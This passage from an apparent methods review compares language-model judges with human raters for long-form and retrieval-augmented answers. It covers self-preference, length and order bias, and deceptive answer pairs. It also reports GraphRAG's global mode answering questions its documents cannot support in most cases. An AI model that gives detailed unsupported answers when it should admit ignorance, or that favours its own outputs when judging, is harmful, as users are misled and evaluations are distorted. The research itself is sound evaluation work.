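| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o did far better than the simpler measures on open-ended questions, where good answers can differ greatly in wording. It did slightly worse than them on WikiEval, but 50 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. A simple search for the expected short answers scored 0.43 on ASQA, about the same as GPT-4o with general instructions.

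In Xian and colleagues' summary row, GPT-4o has a correlation of 0.85 on ANTIQUE, higher than for any of the seven models separately. That row probably pools all the answers, so a judge can score higher by recognising that one model is generally weaker than another, which is easier than telling apart two answers by the same model.

It is also unclear how high the correlations could have gone. The study collected 4,158 ratings, exactly two per answer. If those two were one for each criterion, no second person rated the same answer, so there is no agreement between human judges to compare the correlations with.

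On ANTIQUE, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 matched human ratings slightly better for informativeness than for correctness. Xian and colleagues suggest that models have trouble spotting false statements. Model scores also rose with length more than human scores did, and models rarely gave long answers low marks. (The paper's introduction denies any significant length bias, but its results and conclusion report one.)

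The judges also seemed to favour their own answers. Claude 3.5 beat GPT-4o in 81 per cent of comparisons when Claude was the judge, 66 per cent when GPT-4o was, and 59 per cent when Gemini was. There were no human verdicts on these pairs, so it is unclear which figure is most accurate. All three judges still ranked Claude first, GPT-4o second and Gemini third, so any bias affected only the size of the gaps.

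### *LFQA-E*: hard pairs with a reference answer

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides the human benchmark that Xian and colleagues lack. Its 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons, in English and Chinese, come from Reddit and exam papers. Fan, Ling and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons difficult by pairing human answers that had received similar votes or marks and by using two language models of similar strength.

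Two people judged each pair of answers against a reference answer that experts had checked, and could declare a tie. They took about seven minutes per comparison, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65. Three other people, all with doctorates, then judged pairs under the same rules to show how well a careful person can reproduce the verdicts.

| Judge or rule | Verdicts matched (%) |
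|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 |
| o1-mini | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 |
| Length alone | 47.7 |

The 17-point gap between people and GPT-5 is large. Ties account for some of the gap between people and models. When people declared a tie, GPT-4o, the best model in a separate breakdown, agreed in only 9 per cent of the English pairs and 15 per cent of the Chinese ones. Models nearly always pick a winner, so an evaluator who uses one to compare two equally good systems will get wins and losses that look more decisive than they should.

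Fan and colleagues also examined the models' explanations. The two most common faults were failing to identify an answer's key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false information. The second fault would favour a long answer with errors over a short accurate one.

The human verdicts are imperfect too, because they mostly measure coverage. The judges listed the key information in the reference and chose the answer that contained more of it, so they may not have penalized false details on points that the reference doesn't mention.

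### *LFQA-HP-1M*: nine criteria against forum votes

*LFQA-HP-1M* is much larger, with 1.3 million pairs, but most of its "human judgements" are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A later comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Voters may have rewarded a joke or never read the other comment.

The paper tests whether a simple formula can predict these preferences. Each answer is scored on nine criteria, and logistic regression weights the differences between the two answers' scores. This formula matched 68.3 per cent of the human preferences in a test sample. GPT-4o matched 69.4 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout about 68 per cent. With a sample of this size, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

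Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while factuality had only 0.05. The factuality scores came from VeriScore, run with a small model, and its rejections are unreliable, so the low weight doesn't prove that forum voters ignored errors.

Language models scored coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency, which include the formula's two most important criteria, so the result doesn't show that evaluators can do without model judges. The formula does make the verdict easier to inspect, because anyone can see which criterion decided it. The paper describes the formula as free of length bias, but a model that gives long answers high marks for completeness would pass that bias on.

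GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference on 419 pairs, choosing the longer answer in 248 of them and the shorter in 171. Its accuracy also fell from roughly 69 to 62 per cent when researchers altered a few characters in important words, choosing changes that fooled a smaller model.

### Does the cited passage support the sentence?

Judging whether a cited passage supports a sentence is a narrower task, because the judge needs only those two texts. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 system entries in the track. Each judge decided whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all.

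On 22 topics, people worked from scratch. On another 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o (%) | 56.0 | 72.1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Kendall's tau for ranking the entries by precision | 0.88 | 0.79 |

(The kappas are calculated from the published shares of each combination of labels.)

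Agreement was higher when people saw the label, but that doesn't show that their verdicts were more accurate. The label may have helped them find evidence they would have missed, or they may have accepted it without checking. The topics also differed between the two conditions.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges. In the first group, it found no support for 18 per cent of sentences, while the human judges found none for 35 per cent. This hardly affected the ranking. Tau was 0.88, which means that GPT-4o and the human judges put about 94 per cent of the pairs of entries in the same order. A judge that is equally lenient with all systems can rank them well and still understate the rate of unsupported claims.

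To see who was right, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences. In the group judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and with the original judge 31 per cent. One disputed sentence stated that Taylor Swift had become "less naive" as she matured. The original judge found no support in the cited passage, although the passage quotes a source who describes her as "way less naive". GPT-4o labelled the sentence partially supported, which looks right.

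These figures also give a rough upper limit on agreement between the human judges. Even if the extra judge had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the original judge agreed, the two people would have agreed on only about 70 per cent of all sentences (56 + 0.31 × 44). GPT-4o's 56 per cent agreement with the original judge looks less poor against that limit than against 100 per cent.

But there was only one extra judge, a lenient one who found full support for half of the disputed sentences. Llama 3.1 also agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the original judges, but this is weaker evidence than a second human opinion because models may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or gave partial credit to a passage with only a similar theme, while people tended to overlook evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage.

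### The GraphRAG prompt for comprehensiveness

A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still reward false claims if the instructions don't cover accuracy. The best-known example comes from GraphRAG, a method that Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *From Local to Global* (2024). GraphRAG builds a network of the people, places and other entities in a document collection, summarises groups of related entities, and uses the summaries to answer questions about the whole collection.

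Edge and colleagues compared GraphRAG with ordinary retrieval by having a model judge choose between pairs of answers. The judge's comprehensiveness criterion was how much detail an answer provides to cover the question, whether or not that detail is true, so relevant false claims can also count in an answer's favor.

A criterion can reasonably measure coverage alone if another one tests correctness. The other GraphRAG criteria are diversity, empowerment (whether the answer helps readers understand the topic) and directness, and none of them checks the facts. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) later adopted three of the GraphRAG criteria, using GPT-4o to compare answers to 300 broad questions on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment.

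The usual test questions make a judge more likely to reward unsupported answers. A language model typically writes these questions from a short description of the documents, so the documents may not contain the answers. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question generated for a Harry Potter novel that asks which quantitative methods can predict box office success. The novel can't answer that, so any detailed answer must come from the answering model's memory, and a judge looking only for detail will prefer it to an honest refusal.

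*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on questions that their documents couldn't answer. Ordinary retrieval correctly reported that it lacked the information in 96 per cent of cases, but GraphRAG's "global" mode, which relies on the high-level summaries, did so in only 19 per cent. A small language model wrote the answers, so a stronger one might refuse more often. Still, a system that answers when it shouldn't is likely to look more comprehensive under this prompt.

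### What happened when others repeated the comparisons

Zeng and colleagues also found that evaluations of GraphRAG methods usually showed the two systems' answers in a fixed order. They used LightRAG, one of these methods, to generate two sets of answers to the same questions and compared them. The win rates should have been about equal, but the set shown first could lead by more than 30 percentage points.

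They then compared LightRAG with ordinary retrieval. Under the usual procedure LightRAG won 72 per cent of the time, with its answers always first and usually longer. Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways:

- They judged every pair in both orders and allowed ties.
- They brought the shorter answer up to the length of the longer one.
- They repeated the whole evaluation several times, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair.

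LightRAG's lead disappeared, and ordinary retrieval came out slightly ahead. Another graph-based method, FastGraphRAG, still beat its rivals, mostly by less than 10 points.

The original lead clearly can't be accepted as reported, but the new result doesn't show how much of it came from order and how much from length. The new procedure also uses different questions, which concern specific details in the documents and may suit ordinary retrieval better. Lengthening an answer can add claims as well as words, so it may change the coverage that the judge is supposed to measure.

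*RAG vs. GraphRAG* also found strong order effects when model judges compared summaries. It still found that some graph-based methods did better than ordinary retrieval on questions that require combining several documents, where answers could be marked right or wrong without a model judge.

### Do paired comparisons make model judges worse?

Showing a model both answers at once may itself encourage superficial verdicts. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared judging answers in pairs with scoring each answer separately, using two sets of answers. MT-Bench has ordinary answers, while LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instructions and the other doesn't but looks better. The table shows how often each method picked the answer that people preferred.

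| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scored separately (%) | Deceptive pairs, compared (%) | Ordinary pairs, scored separately (%) | Ordinary pairs, compared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Every judge did worse on the deceptive pairs when it compared answers directly than when it scored them separately, but the loss shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison was better. Ties may partly explain that advantage, because two answers with the same whole-number score counted as a tie on MT-Bench, while finer scores separated the answers in the deceptive pairs.

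Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations for wrong verdicts on deceptive pairs, and 64 of them correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it. Having the model assess each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on these pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 per cent, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's.

These results may not conflict with the finding of Gienapp and colleagues that people agree about twice as well when they compare answers as when they score them one at a time, because that study measured agreement between people, while Jeong and colleagues measured whether models picked the right answer. If a direct comparison draws everyone's attention to the longer answer, people will agree more even when the longer answer is worse. Comparing answers could also help people without helping models, since a person who struggles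 to decide between a 3 and a 4 may easily see which of two answers explains more. Nobody has settled this by testing people and models in both formats on the same deceptive pairs.

Deceptive pairs arise naturally when one answer covers more than the other but contains false claims. It therefore makes sense to have a model judge check each answer separately for correctness and compare answers directly on qualities such as clarity or depth.

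### *CompareDR*: separate checks and comparisons together

CompareDR combines the two methods for research reports. A model judge scores each report separately on specific requirements, such as whether it includes the assumptions behind a market estimate. The judge then compares pairs of reports, in both orders, on reasoning, synthesis and readability, and looks up selected claims in outside sources.

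With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the combined method matched the human verdict on 69 of 80 pairs of reports (86.25 per cent), and a plain GPT-5.5 prompt with both full reports matched it on 67. The evaluation of nine systems used at least 688 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the combined method's two-pair advantage doesn't justify that much computation.

The 86.25 per cent measures agreement with one member of the project team, who labelled all 80 pairs. There is no second set of labels to show how often people would agree on these pairs. The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues agreed only 55 per cent of the time, but the pairs in that study may have been harder, since Wu and colleagues deliberately included some with large differences in machine scores. The method missed all seven ties and was right on 95 per cent of the other 73 pairs.

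For a second test, which doesn't depend on one person's preferences, Wu and colleagues made a better, a worse and an equally good version of each of 40 reports. Human reviewers approved the planned changes and confirmed the results. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash then judged the reports, once with the combined method and once by scoring each report separately on the same criteria.

| Revised version | Combined method correct (%) | Separate scores correct (%) |
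|---|---|---|
| Better | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| Worse | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| Equally good | 66.7 | 74.4 |

The combined method recognised most improvements but fewer than half of the deteriorations. These figures are somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues chose the cut-off for a tie using the same reports. The method's advantage over separate scoring was mostly in readability. Of the 18 changes that concerned the evidence, the combined method judged 8 correctly and separate scoring judged 9 correctly.

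The revisions mainly changed the analysis, qualifications and presentation but kept the facts and topics, so they don't show whether the judge would detect a false date or a missing fact.

Checking claims against outside sources did not change the main result, as the method matched 69 of 80 human verdicts with or without the findings. Perhaps few reports contained errors that mattered. But the reviewer received only the question, the definitions and the two reports, and may not have looked anything up. If so, a model judge that found a real error and changed its verdict would have been marked wrong for disagreeing with the reviewer. Pairs with planted errors, like those that Findeis and colleagues gave to people, avoid this problem because the right verdict is known in advance.
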